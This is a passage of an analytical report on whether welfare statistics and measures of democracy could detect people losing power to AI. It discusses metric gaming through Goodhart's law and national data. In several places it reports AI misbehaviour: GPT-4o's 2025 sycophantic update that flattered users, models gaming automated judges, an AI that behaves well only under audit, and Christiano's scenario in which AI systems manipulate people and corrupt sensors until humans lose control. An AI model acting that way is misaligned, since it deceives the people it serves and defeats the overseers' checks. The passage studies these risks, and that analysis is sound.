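| Delegated actions | The user hands over some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life |

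They also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely: treating the AI as an authority, being attached to it, depending on it, and being vulnerable. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations and a stronger one rated the rest. Over 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since a rater who called every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

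Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common of the three severe problems, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 of the 1.5 million. Each of the other two appeared in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs.

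They also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In 0.018%, users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the AI wrote and then regretting it. The true rates are probably higher, because many people who regret following advice never tell the chatbot.

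To find out how users felt about such conversations, the researchers rated a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems got a thumbs up more often than average. So did conversations in which users had actually adopted false beliefs. But when there were signs that users had acted or judged against their own values, the thumbs-up rate was well below average, probably because many of these users had expressed regret.

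Satisfaction therefore seems to be a poor warning when people don't know that anything has gone wrong, and a better one when they do. This supports the masking argument on a small scale. But people who want the AI to agree with them may give a thumbs up to any friendly answer, and they are rating one conversation rather than how their lives are going. The study covers a single company's product, and Anthropic researchers took part in it.

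Moderate and severe potential also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, including within the riskiest topics. The kinds of people who leave ratings may have changed, so the increase is weak evidence that the problem is growing.

The study does not measure political power. Sharma and colleagues say that even a prisoner can be empowered within his situation if he understands it and acts on his own values. Citizens of the imagined country could do the same, so the study's method would not detect their loss of political power.

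### Rich countries without political freedom

Some oil-rich monarchies come close to the imagined country. Nord and colleagues list Saudi Arabia among the countries with the lowest democracy scores in 2025, and Brunei's sultan rules without an elected parliament. Yet the UNDP puts both in its highest category of human development. Their citizens have had good incomes and long lives for decades with little say in government, so welfare can stay high for a long time even when people lack political power.

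Equatorial Guinea is a less reassuring case. It has exported oil since the 1990s under a president who took power in 1979, and life expectancy is still only in the low sixties. Where citizens have no power, their welfare depends heavily on how their rulers choose to spend the money. All these rulers also still need people as soldiers, officials and workers. According to Kulveit and colleagues, they can use their wealth to keep elites and the army loyal. A government with automated security forces would not have to share even that much of its wealth.

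### Famines and Soviet babies

Amartya Sen argued in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no functioning democracy with a reasonably free press has ever had a major famine. Newspapers report hunger early, and governments that ignore it can lose elections. In China, by contrast, the famine of 1958–61 killed around 30 million people while the government persisted with disastrous policies.

But the best evidence against treating democracy as a guarantee of welfare also comes from Sen. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), he and Jean Drèze compared ordinary death rates in the 1980s, which were about 12 per 1,000 people in India and 7 in China. With a population of 781 million, India had about 3.9 million more deaths a year than it would have had at China's rate. Every eight years, that adds up to roughly as many deaths as the Chinese famine caused.

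Ranking India and China by death rate would have correctly put China ahead in most years. Indians' political power did little for their health in normal times, but it probably protected them from one kind of catastrophe. The current year's death rate does not measure that protection.

While the Soviet Union reported economic growth, death rates rose for some groups, including babies. The official infant mortality rate rose from 22.9 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 27.9 in 1974, and the government then stopped publishing it. Some demographers think part of the rise came from better recording of deaths, especially in Central Asia, but the decision to stop publishing the rate suggests that officials found it embarrassing.

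Infant mortality was much less useful as a warning about loss of power. Soviet citizens had lost any effective vote by the early 1920s, and infant mortality fell enormously over the following decades. It then rose in the 1970s. If it rose because citizens had no say, the warning came about half a century after they lost their vote.

### Votes and happiness in Switzerland

Switzerland offers a way to test whether people feel better when they have more political power. Its 26 cantons share a national government but differ in how easily citizens can force a vote on a law, a constitutional change or public spending. In *Happiness, Economy and Institutions*, Frey and Stutzer (2000) scored these rights from 1 to 6 and compared the scores with the life satisfaction of about 6,000 residents interviewed in 1992. People in cantons with stronger rights were more satisfied, even after adjusting for income,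 employment, education and other personal characteristics.

Frey and Stutzer suggest two reasons: politicians under closer control may do more of what citizens want, and people may enjoy taking part. Frey, Kucher and Stutzer, in *Outcome, Process & Power in Direct Democracy*, likewise conclude that people benefit from the political process itself, apart from its results. If they are right, life satisfaction should fall at least a little when votes stop mattering.

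Everyone in a canton has the same political rights, so the six thousand answers amount to a comparison among 26 places that differ in many other ways. Later studies also cast doubt on the link. Sousa-Poza, Dorn and colleagues (2008), in *Direct Democracy and Life Satisfaction Revisited*, used newer data and took account of religion and language. They found no robust relationship after adjusting for language, and stronger rights made no difference among people who spoke the same language. Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter (2012), in *Does Satisfaction with Democracy Really Increase Happiness?*, separated satisfaction with life from satisfaction with how democracy works, and they too found very little evidence of a robust effect on happiness.

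The later studies are more convincing, because German-speaking and French-speaking Swiss people may differ in how they answer such questions as well as in their political rights. A hedonist could take the results as a sign that political power matters little, while someone who values self-government could take them as a sign that life satisfaction is a poor way to detect its loss. However, every canton is democratic, so the results don't show how people would feel if voting changed nothing.

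Losing work would probably affect satisfaction much more. In Frey and Stutzer's data, unemployment lowered the chance of being completely satisfied by 21 percentage points. If AI took people's jobs and their political influence at the same time, satisfaction might fall, but a government could wrongly attribute the fall to job losses alone.

### What a direct measure adds

Ratings of democracy can change much faster than incomes or death rates. The V-Dem Institute reports that the United States' score on the Liberal Democracy Index fell by 24% in one year, which took the country from 20th to 51st place among 179. Nord and colleagues report that the score for the legislature's checks on the president fell by a third in 2025 while the scores for elections stayed stable, so an index that covered only elections would have missed the decline.

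World figures also fit the masking argument. The population-weighted average democracy score has fallen by 30% since its peak in 2003 and is back to its 1978 level, while UNDP's global Human Development Index rose for most of that time. Someone who watched only that index would not have known that 41% of the world's people now live in countries that are becoming less democratic. Human development might have risen faster if democracy had not declined.

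These declines come from human leaders taking power from other humans, which experts know how to recognise. V-Dem's ratings also rest on expert judgment, and the project corrects past scores each year as it recruits more experts and improves its data. The ratings would be more useful for measuring human power lost to AI if V-Dem asked its experts how often elected officials reject an AI system's advice and whether those officials could manage without it.

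### What would settle the question

To find out whether prosperity is masking a loss of power, researchers should measure how often citizens get their way when they disagree with officials, AI suppliers or the AI systems themselves. Each year they could survey people about a few hundred decisions before the government announced its plans, then pick out those on which most citizens wanted something different from what one of these parties proposed. If citizens got their way on these decisions as often as before while AI did more of the work, they would have delegated tasks without losing power. If they got their way less and less often while incomes and life satisfaction did not fall, Kulveit and colleagues would be right that prosperity was masking the loss.

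Researchers would need a different test to find out whether the loss matters for welfare. Suppose 40 towns let AI systems run their social care, and in 20 of them, chosen at random, residents' panels can overrule the system. On Davidson's view, residents in both groups of towns should do about equally well if the AI is well aligned. On the insurance view, they would do equally well in good years, but those without panels would do worse once looking after them became expensive, for example when a council had to cut its budget. Researchers could also ask people who had lived under both arrangements how much worse a service they would accept to keep a panel. Their answers would help show how much people value having a say for its own sake, though a hedonist could still think they are mistaken to value it that way.

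After five years, half of the towns without panels could set them up to see whether residents could still run them. Welfare statistics give enough warning only if they fall while people can still take power back. The warning would be early enough if care got worse after three years and new panels still worked after five. If care got worse only after eight years, and by then nobody in the town knew how to run it without the AI, the warning would have come too late. Even a reassuring result might not hold for a whole country, because a town can call on national courts and voters for help, while a country that had lost power might have nobody to call on.

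## How each measure could be gamed

A council that wanted to keep its AI system could spoil the 40-town experiment by leaving complaints out of its records, hiring extra carers for the weeks when researchers visited, or persuading residents that panels were a waste of time. People will be similarly tempted to game any measure of whether AI is going well once money, votes or permission to sell a product depends on it.

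The British economist Charles Goodhart noticed the problem in monetary policy. In 1975 he wrote that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). The psychologist Donald Campbell went further. He warned that the more we use a social indicator to make decisions, the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor", which is now called Campbell's law. For example, if teachers drop music and history to drill pupils for a reading test, the test becomes a worse guide to how well schools are teaching, as Goodhart described, and the pupils also get a worse education, as Campbell warned.

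### Four ways a measure can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways that pursuing a measure can break its link with the goal. The examples in the table are invented.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Picking the highest scores also picks the luckiest errors | A ministry tries 100 AI tutors and keeps the one whose pupils report the highest life satisfaction |
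| Extremal | The measure reaches values where its old link with welfare no longer holds | More free time goes with better lives while most adults have jobs, then AI removes nearly all the jobs |
| Causal | Someone raises the measure by a route that bypasses welfare | People who talk more are less lonely, so a city hands out chatbots to increase minutes of conversation |
| Adversarial | Someone with different aims manipulates the measure | An app that earns a bonus for satisfied users closes the accounts of unhappy ones |

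Regressional failure needs no dishonesty, and nobody who uses an imperfect measure can avoid it. If a score is the true value plus a random error, and both follow bell curves, then

expected true lead = measured lead × (variance of true values / variance of scores)

Suppose the winning tutor's pupils rate their lives 0.4 points above the average for all 100 tutors, and half of the variance in scores comes from error. The tutor's true lead is then probably about 0.2 points, so the ministry has overestimated the benefit but still chosen a good tutor.

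The result can be much worse if errors are usually small but occasionally enormous. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme true values, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. One tutor might have discovered that pupils rate their lives 10 if it praises them just before the survey. Its error would be bigger than any real difference between the other 99, so the ministry would choose that tutor even if its pupils learned nothing.

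### Lying, teaching to the test and changing people

Suppose a government pays residential homes according to how satisfied their residents say they are. A manager could write false scores on the forms. She could find out when the survey takes place and serve better food that week. Or she could tell residents every day how lucky they are, until those who wanted more visitors stop wanting them.

An inspector can catch false scores by asking some of the residents again, and special treatment by arriving unannounced. Neither method works on residents who have changed, because they give everyone the same sincere answer. It is even debatable whether the manager has cheated them. If the residents really feel better, a hedonist may say she has earned the money. A desire theorist might object that the residents would reject the change if they understood how she produced it, and an objective list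 theorist might object that they still have no visitors.

### Growth that satellites cannot see

GDP provides some of the best evidence of false reporting, because it can be checked against satellite records of light at night. Lights tend to get brighter as an economy grows, and a finance ministry can't easily fake them. Martinez (2017), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates*, compared them with the GDP that governments reported. His data cover 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, according to the Becker Friedman Institute.

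For the same increase in night-time light, autocracies reported more economic growth than democracies did. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%, reporting 2.7% when true growth is 2%. Over 21 years, a government doing this would report total growth of 75% for an economy that had grown by 52%.

The gap remained when Martinez allowed for the structure of the economy and its level of development. These could make light and output relate differently in autocracies for innocent reasons, such as a greater reliance on mining. The gap was also larger where governments had more reason to exaggerate or faced weaker checks. In the Harris School of Public Policy interview *Luis Martinez exposes way dictators exaggerate economic performance* (2022), he adds that the exaggeration is concentrated in public investment and government spending. Trade figures, which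 other countries can check, show little sign of it. This pattern is hard to explain without deliberate manipulation.

By official figures, five of the 20 fastest-growing countries in the period were democracies, but after Martinez's adjustment, ten were.

Night lights may become a less reliable check on reported GDP as AI spreads. A data centre can add billions of dollars to GDP while emitting little light at night, so an honest government with a large AI industry could appear to be exaggerating its GDP. Researchers would have to re-estimate the relationship between light and output, using countries whose figures they trusted.

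### What officials call a death

Officials can't easily hide a death, but they often decide how to classify it. Infant mortality includes babies who die just after birth but not those who die just before it. Cuba has long reported very low infant mortality, and *Cuban infant mortality and longevity* (Berdine, Geloso and Powell, 2018) points out that its doctors face penalties for missing health targets. Cuba has reported nearly six deaths late in pregnancy for every death in the first week of life, compared with between 1.04 and 3.03 in other countries with available data.

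Suppose a country reported 12 late fetal deaths and two first-week deaths per 1,000 births, a ratio of six to one. If the true ratio were three to one, the 14 deaths would divide into 10.5 and 3.5, so doctors would have kept 1.5 deaths per 1,000 births out of the infant mortality figures by recording them as late fetal deaths. FEE, a free-market foundation strongly opposed to Cuba's government, reports a detailed academic estimate by Gonzalez that Cuba's infant mortality in 2004 was between 7.45 and 11.46 per 1,000, compared with the official rate of 5.8.

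Large differences can also arise without cheating. *Variation in classification of live birth with newborn period death* examined 31 hospitals in one state, where the reported infant mortality rate was 8.95 per 1,000. The rate would have been 7.50 if every hospital had classified deaths like the group that most often recorded them as fetal, and 10.64 if every hospital had followed the group that did so least often. An unusual ratio is therefore a good reason to inspect the records, but it doesn't prove that doctors falsified them. In Cuba, though, the penalties do give doctors a motive to falsify records.

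The COVID-19 pandemic produced a much larger gap. Governments reported 5.42 million deaths from the disease in 2020 and 2021. In *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*, Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues (2022) estimated that 14.83 million more people died of any cause in those two years than would be expected in normal times, which is 2.74 times the reported number.

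Some of those people died because the pandemic disrupted other medical care, and many of the missing COVID deaths were honest omissions. *Estimating the severity of COVID-19* found that deaths in a sample of towns in Lombardy, the Italian region that the virus hit early, rose from 5,438 in March 2019 to 14,613 in March 2020. That was an increase of 9,175, but by 28 March the regional government had registered only 4,712 deaths there as COVID deaths. Places that could not test many people could not count COVID deaths properly. *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic* gives limited testing as one explanation for the missing deaths, but adds that political considerations seem to have prevented accurate reporting in some places.

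Moscow's figures look more suspicious. If deaths happen independently and average 100 a day, the daily count should typically vary by about ten in either direction. In an epidemic it should vary more, because people infect each other. *Estimation of the probability of daily fluctuations of incidence of COVID-19* found that Moscow's counts varied less from day to day than chance would predict. Counts for the rest of Russia did not show this pattern, and Poland's varied more than chance would predict, as expected in an epidemic. The paper concludes that officials deliberately smoothed Moscow's numbers.

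Total deaths are hard to fake, but a few hundred suicides linked to chatbots would be too few to notice in the total. A count of chatbot-related deaths would be more informative, but someone would have to decide which deaths to include. Healthy years also depend on how conditions are classified. In the earlier companion app example, relabelling 500,000 people's mild depression as mild anxiety would cut the recorded harm by about four-fifths.

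### Survey questions and flattering chatbots

A survey office can change average reported life satisfaction by changing which questions come before it. In 2009 Gallup asked some Americans about politics before asking them to rate their lives, and skipped the political questions for others. The economist Angus Deaton found that those asked about politics rated their lives about 0.6 points lower, a bigger drop than the financial crisis caused at its worst. If a country with 50 million adults removed such questions from its survey, it could report a gain of 30 million WELLBYs a year (one WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year), worth £390 billion at the UK Treasury's value of £13,000 each. Keeping the order of questions fixed and publishing it prevents this at almost no cost.

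AI companies can influence what people say about a product by changing how it treats them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI trains its models to give answers that score well on several reward signals, such as correctness and safety, and for this update it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The version it finished releasing on 25 April 2025 flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

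OpenAI's pre-release tests had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because users had reacted well. Two days later it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and on 28 April it began to restore the previous version. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

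This is weaker evidence about life satisfaction than it may seem, because a thumbs-up for one answer is very different from a rating of a whole life, and because OpenAI thought several changes had combined to cause the problem, including one to how the model remembered users. Still, the company made its product worse for people while their approval looked good, without intending to manipulate anyone. The study of 1.5 million Claude conversations also found that users tend to approve of some conversations that could leave them with false beliefs.

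OpenAI now plans to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help against flattery that people tire of, but would do less to stop a product that slowly changed what they wanted. People also caught the April update quickly because it was a sudden change from a model they knew. If the same change had taken two years, they might have got used to it.

### Years at school and places in a ranking

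A government can raise its Human Development Index by keeping children in school longer, whether or not they learn anything. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2018*, nearly three-quarters of third-grade pupils in rural India could not work out 46 minus 17, and half still could not in fifth grade. The index counts those two years in full. Most governments that expanded schooling probably meant well, but a government that cared only about its score would have little reason to spend money on better teaching.

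The World Bank also publishes learning-adjusted years, which multiply time at school by how well pupils do in tests. This is a better measure than time at school alone, but it is more tempting to cheat on. In Atlanta, where test results affected teachers' careers and bonuses, state investigators reported in 2011 that 178 teachers and principals in 44 schools had taken part in cheating, for example by correcting pupils' answers. Coursework grades will also rise if AI does the work, so statisticians will need supervised tests marked by people other than the pupils' teachers.

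The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked countries each year by how easy they made it to run a company. The 2018 edition placed China 78th, but after a review the bank said China should have been 85th. A law firm that the bank hired to investigate reported in 2021 that senior leaders had pressed staff to improve China's position while the bank was asking its member countries, including China, for more capital. Kristalina Georgieva, the bank's chief executive at the time of the changes, denied wrongdoing, and the International Monetary Fund, which she had gone on to lead, kept her in her job. The bank abolished the ranking in September 2021.

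*Doing Business* also gave governments a reason to improve only what it measured. India rose from 142nd to 63rd in five years, but its rank was based on Delhi and Mumbai alone. Simpler rules in those cities could help companies there, but someone running a workshop elsewhere might see no difference. If governments or investors start to rely on a ranking of AI models by how well they support human flourishing, developers will have the same reason to improve whatever the test covers. The ranking's publisher shouldn't depend on those developers for money.

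### A human signature

An organisation can easily fake human control by paying a person to approve whatever a machine proposes. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. An algorithm had picked out the claims, and the doctors signed the refusals in batches. Cigna called the report biased and incomplete, and said the process was meant to speed up payment for routine tests. A count of decisions made by humans would have included all of these refusals, however little time the doctors spent on them.

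A law that required a minimum number of humans in every important decision could create many more jobs like this. Other targets are almost as easy to meet without giving anyone more control. Officials required to override 4% of an AI system's recommendations can reverse trivial ones, and those required to spend a minute on each case can leave it open on the screen. Tests with planted errors are harder to game, as long as neither the officials nor the AI supplier can tell which cases are tests.

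### What AI adds

Most of the cheating so far took people time and effort. AI can search far faster for ways to raise a score, and this can go wrong even if nobody intends to cheat. Suppose one in every 10,000 possible versions of a chatbot gets high satisfaction scores by manipulating its users. A company that tries 100 versions has about a 1% chance of finding one, but a company whose software tries 100,000 is almost certain to. If manipulation produces the highest scores, the company will release a manipulative version. Manheim and Garrabrant argue for this reason that Goodhart's law matters especially for AI.

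AI systems may also game measures on purpose. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied models trained to score well with an automated judge of quality. It describes how such a model might write longer answers because good answers are often long. The paper considered the models of the time too weak to manipulate the judge deliberately, but warned that later ones might do so. Models are now far more capable, so the 2022 assessment offers little reassurance about them.

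AI could also weaken the statistics by helping to produce them. Statistical offices could use models to classify causes of death or to fill in answers for people who ignore a survey. Filling in answers relies on the assumption that people who don't reply would answer like similar people who do. If heavy users of companion apps stopped answering surveys, the model would assign them the life satisfaction of people who still answered, and the average would not show the harm.

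Companies that sell AI also hold most of the records of how people use it. Coyle and Poquiz want technology firms to share data with national statistical offices under rules that protect privacy. Without such an arrangement, a company can decide which figures to publish and how to define them. For example, the public knows about the good test results for the GPT-4o update because OpenAI chose to describe them.

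### Getting what we can measure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks that this problem could eventually cause people to lose control over their future. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob find out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants is much harder, because no quick test shows whether the help has succeeded. Machine learning is extremely good at the first kind of task. Christiano therefore expects it to widen the gap between progress on goals that are easy to measure, such as reported life satisfaction and wealth on paper, and progress on goals that are hard to measure, such as a good life and real control over resources.

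In his scenario, police forces lower the number of complaints, at first by preventing crime and later by hiding failures and intimidating people who complain. Investors own increasingly profitable companies, but their advisers manipulate them into believing they are influencing the world. For a while people notice these problems and choose better measures. Eventually society becomes too complicated for them to check the measures without AI, and relying on AI raises the same problem again. People really do get richer for some time, so even experts disagree about whether anything has gone wrong. A country that slows down falls behind its rivals. Looking prosperous is also one of the goals the systems pursue.

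Carl Shulman, replying to the post, doubted that this halfway state would last. He argued that people would use fairly well aligned AI systems to build better ones and undo the manipulation, unless they had already lost the power to do so, in which case they would soon lose nearly everything else. *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI* raises another objection, that AI systems may learn richer goals than the simple ones in their training, as people do when someone explains a new job to them.

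That objection is stronger now that people instruct AI systems in ordinary language and a model can explain the difference between flattery and help. But a company still decides which model to release, and OpenAI released the flattering one because its numbers were good. Christiano himself thought it more likely than not that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. His argument is a good reason to protect some measures from this pressure before governments rely on them.

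### Making measures harder to game

*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) treats some distortion of metrics as unavoidable. A realistic aim is to make gaming a measure harder than improving people's lives.

One defence is to have someone independent collect the figures. Karlinsky and Kobak (2021), in *The World Mortality Dataset*, gathered death counts from 89 countries and territories during the pandemic and found that many governments had reported a tenth or less of their COVID deaths. For Ireland they used a website where families post death notices, and lowered the total by 5% because it was slightly higher than official counts for the same weeks. But this only works if someone has recorded the deaths. India and China told Karlinsky and Kobak that they had no such data, and even Msemburi and colleagues, working with the World Health Organization, had monthly national figures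 for only 100 countries, six of them in its African region. For AI, the equivalent of a death register is the companies' own usage records, which researchers can't see unless a company agrees or a law requires it.

Random audits work well against widespread lying. If 3% of a company's incident reports are false and an inspector checks 100 at random, she has a 95% chance of picking at least one false report. If only one report in 1,000 is false, her chance is below 10%, so a company could still hide a few very serious incidents. She also has to recognise that a report is false. An AI system that could distinguish an audit from ordinary work might behave well only during the audit.

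Governments could also make some measures, such as a national life satisfaction survey, harder to game by preventing companies from training on the answers, not tying officials' pay to them, and changing some questions unpredictably each year. This would protect the survey only partially, because a chatbot that learns to win a thumbs-up may also learn to raise people's answers to a survey that was never used in its training. A measure that affected no decisions would be safe from gaming but useless, so one compromise is to let a bad result start an investigation without rewarding anyone for a good one. OpenAI promised something similar for its own releases after its failed update, saying it would block a launch on its testers' judgement even when the numbers looked good.

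The best protection is probably to compare measures that are hard to fake together. Night lights can expose false GDP figures, and total deaths can expose missing COVID deaths. Researchers already treat household survey data as improbable if it shows 2.4 or more stillbirths for every first-week death, according to *Measuring stillbirth and perinatal mortality rates through household surveys*. *Anti-clustering in the national SARS-CoV-2 daily infection counts* found that suspiciously smooth daily figures were more common in countries with less press freedom, which suggests that checking for smoothness detects real manipulation.

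Cross-checks have their own errors. Msemburi and colleagues first estimated 195,000 excess deaths in Germany, then 122,000 after correcting how they predicted normal deaths. People who cheat can also learn which checks to expect. Autocracies seem to leave their trade figures alone and exaggerate elsewhere, and an official who knows about the smoothness test can add random variation to invented numbers. AI would make it easy to invent a whole set of consistent figures. In the discussion of Christiano's post, Shulman quoted an earlier warning that it is much easier to control what sensors record than to make the world good. Christiano replied that most ways of corrupting sensors would leave hints along the way, which a weaker AI could notice, though he expected this to stop working eventually. Checks that rely on separate organisations and physical evidence should keep working for longer than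 checks on a single database.

Cross-checks can give some warning when a product has changed the people who answer. Users of a companion app may say they are content and have plenty of support, while time-use diaries show they are alone every evening. Researchers could then pay a random group to give up the app for a month and ask them again. If their answers about what they want from life changed, the app had probably been influencing them. If not, the app might have had no effect, or a month might be too short to undo several years of influence.

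## Can the measures detect AI's effects, and in time?

Measuring AI's effect on a country's welfare requires estimating what would have happened without AI. If average life satisfaction falls by 0.2 points in a year when AI use doubles, the cause might be rising rents or a war, and AI might even have kept the fall from being larger. Researchers can measure an app's effect on people by paying a random group to give it up for a month, because only chance decides who goes without it, but no government can run that experiment on a whole country.

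### Trials, early adopters and national trends

Randomised trials are the best way to isolate AI's effects, but only for narrow questions. In the Swedish breast screening trial, the additional cancers found could be attributed to AI because the control group was screened without it, and some of the chatbot trials had a similar comparison. But a trial can't measure effects that appear only when everyone has the technology. Suppose 1,000 people compete for 100 jobs, and researchers give a random half of them an AI model that writes excellent applications. The half with AI gets 70 of the jobs and the other half gets 30, so AI appears to raise a person's chance of a job from 6% to 14%. But if all 1,000 people had the model, there would still be only 100 jobs, and each person would have a 10% chance, the same as if nobody had it.

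Researchers can also use the fact that some firms and regions adopt AI earlier than others. The usual estimate is

effect = change among early adopters − change among everyone else

If junior hiring falls by 8% at firms that adopt AI and by 3% at other firms, the estimated effect is a fall of 5 percentage points. Higher interest rates don't distort this estimate if they affect both groups equally. But firms choose when to adopt, and a firm might buy AI and stop hiring because it is in trouble. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, point out other difficulties. Data on who uses AI are poor, firms may change their hiring before they adopt it, and adopters affect other firms. If adopters take customers from their rivals, the rivals will cut jobs too, and the comparison will make AI look less harmful than it is.

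Studies of this kind have had mixed results so far. Meng and Chen's *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes one study that found slower junior hiring at firms that adopted AI, and a Danish study that found no extra decline for young workers whose employers had adopted it. In a third, firms that adopted the coding assistant Copilot hired more entry-level software engineers.

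National trends include all the knock-on effects of AI, so they come closest to showing whether a country is better off. But researchers can't observe the same country without AI, so they have to compare the trend with a projection, and the result depends on which projection they choose.

Both methods also need a consistent measure of how much AI people use. The US Census Bureau found that 25.0% of American workplaces used AI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). But the bureau widened its question in November 2025 to cover AI in any business function, so that figure isn't directly comparable with earlier ones. Coyle and Poquiz add that business surveys typically record whether a firm uses AI but not how much it spends or on what. Such surveys count a bank where one team has tried a chatbot the same as a bank that has replaced its call centre with AI.

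### How many people a survey has to ask

Suppose a survey asks 1,000 people a year to rate their lives, which is about as many as Gallup interviews in most countries, and asks different people each time. If the standard deviation of the answers is 2, the change in the average from one year to the next has to exceed

1.96 × 2 × √(2/1,000) ≈ 0.175

before it stands out from chance at the usual 95% level. The 2 under the square root is there because both years' averages contain sampling error.

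Now suppose AI puts 5% of adults out of work. *The Origins of Happiness* (2018), by the economist Andrew Clark and colleagues, estimates that unemployment lowers life satisfaction by about 0.7 points on average. The national average would then fall by 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035 points, a fifth of the smallest change the survey could detect.

The survey would need about 25,000 people a year for a 50% chance of detecting that fall, and about 51,000 for an 80% chance. If AI put another 5% of adults out of work every year, a survey of 1,000 would take about five years to show a clear decline, by which time a quarter of adults would have lost their jobs. Fitting a line through all the years instead of comparing the first with the last would not detect the decline sooner. Unemployment figures would show the job losses much earlier. The survey would matter more for harms that no other statistic covers,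 such as loneliness or a loss of purpose, but an effect of the same size would be just as hard to detect.

Surveys that focus on the occupations losing jobs need far fewer people. Suppose all the lost jobs are in occupations that employ a fifth of adults, where one person in four loses their job. Average life satisfaction in those occupations falls by 0.175. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between this change and the change in other occupations, researchers would need about 4,100 people in each group each year, or 8,200 in total instead of 51,000. The comparison would also remove the effect of anything that lowered life satisfaction equally in both groups, such as a pandemic. Interviewing the same people every year would reduce the number needed by a further 60% if their answers in successive years have a correlation of 0.6.

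Researchers would have to group people by the jobs they held before AI arrived, and keep interviewing anyone who left those jobs. Otherwise people who lost their jobs would drop out of the group exposed to AI, and those still in it might seem content. Even this design would miss people who were never hired, since they have no former occupation. The American evidence suggests that AI may have affected them most.

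### American jobs in late 2026

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate of missing white-collar jobs in the United States by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market. The country has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, but would have 33.4 million if their number had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the shortfall to a lack of hiring, not layoffs.

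AI is only one possible cause of the gap. Interest rates also rose, and many companies had hired far too many people during the pandemic. The size of the gap also depends on the projection. If the projection assumed that growth after 2019 was half a percentage point a year slower than before, the expected number of jobs would be about 32.3 million, and the gap would be roughly three-quarters smaller. A more specific clue in the report is the share of job postings that are for entry-level work. In industries that use AI widely, that share was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while across the wider economy it had hardly changed.

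Goldman Sachs, an investment bank, instead counts layoffs that companies blame on AI. Lichtenberg gives its total as 208,000 between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. The count leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. As of June, the bank's own model put the net loss in affected industries at about 11,000 jobs a month. But the count could also be too high, because a chief executive may prefer blaming AI to admitting that sales are falling. Some companies also cut staff to pay for AI, which is different from replacing those staff with AI.

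In May 2026 employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 planned job cuts, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. By October the monthly figure had fallen 97%, to 1,265. AI can't have become that much worse at replacing people in five months, which suggests that the figures depend heavily on what companies choose to say.

Strong GDP growth doesn't establish how much AI has contributed either. Spending on AI hardware in the United States is $697 billion above its 2022 level, an increase equal to 2.1% of GDP. Many of the chips are imported, and imports don't count towards GDP, so the direct contribution is smaller. Some of the money would also have gone into other investments without AI. The rest reflects companies' expectation that AI will be valuable, and the spending would be the same for now even if they were wrong. Building data centres has also created jobs. Goldman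 estimates that related construction employment has grown by 319,000 more than the normal trend since 2022. Subtracting the 208,000 layoffs from this figure wouldn't give AI's net effect on jobs, because neither figure covers all the gains or losses, and the construction jobs end when the building is finished.

### Young workers

The most detailed evidence comes from payroll records of between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month. Brynjolfsson and colleagues divided occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI, meaning how many of their tasks AI could help with, and followed employment from November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to June 2026. Employment at the firms they studied rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed occupations. They therefore found no evidence that AI had displaced workers across the economy.

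Among people aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as much as in the other three (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). Older workers had no comparable gap. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the workers in the data, so the change in their employment barely affects the overall average.

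Several details suggest AI caused the decline. It was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with their own work. The gap was 15% in July 2025 and has widened since, long after interest rates peaked. It remains when the researchers exclude technology firms.

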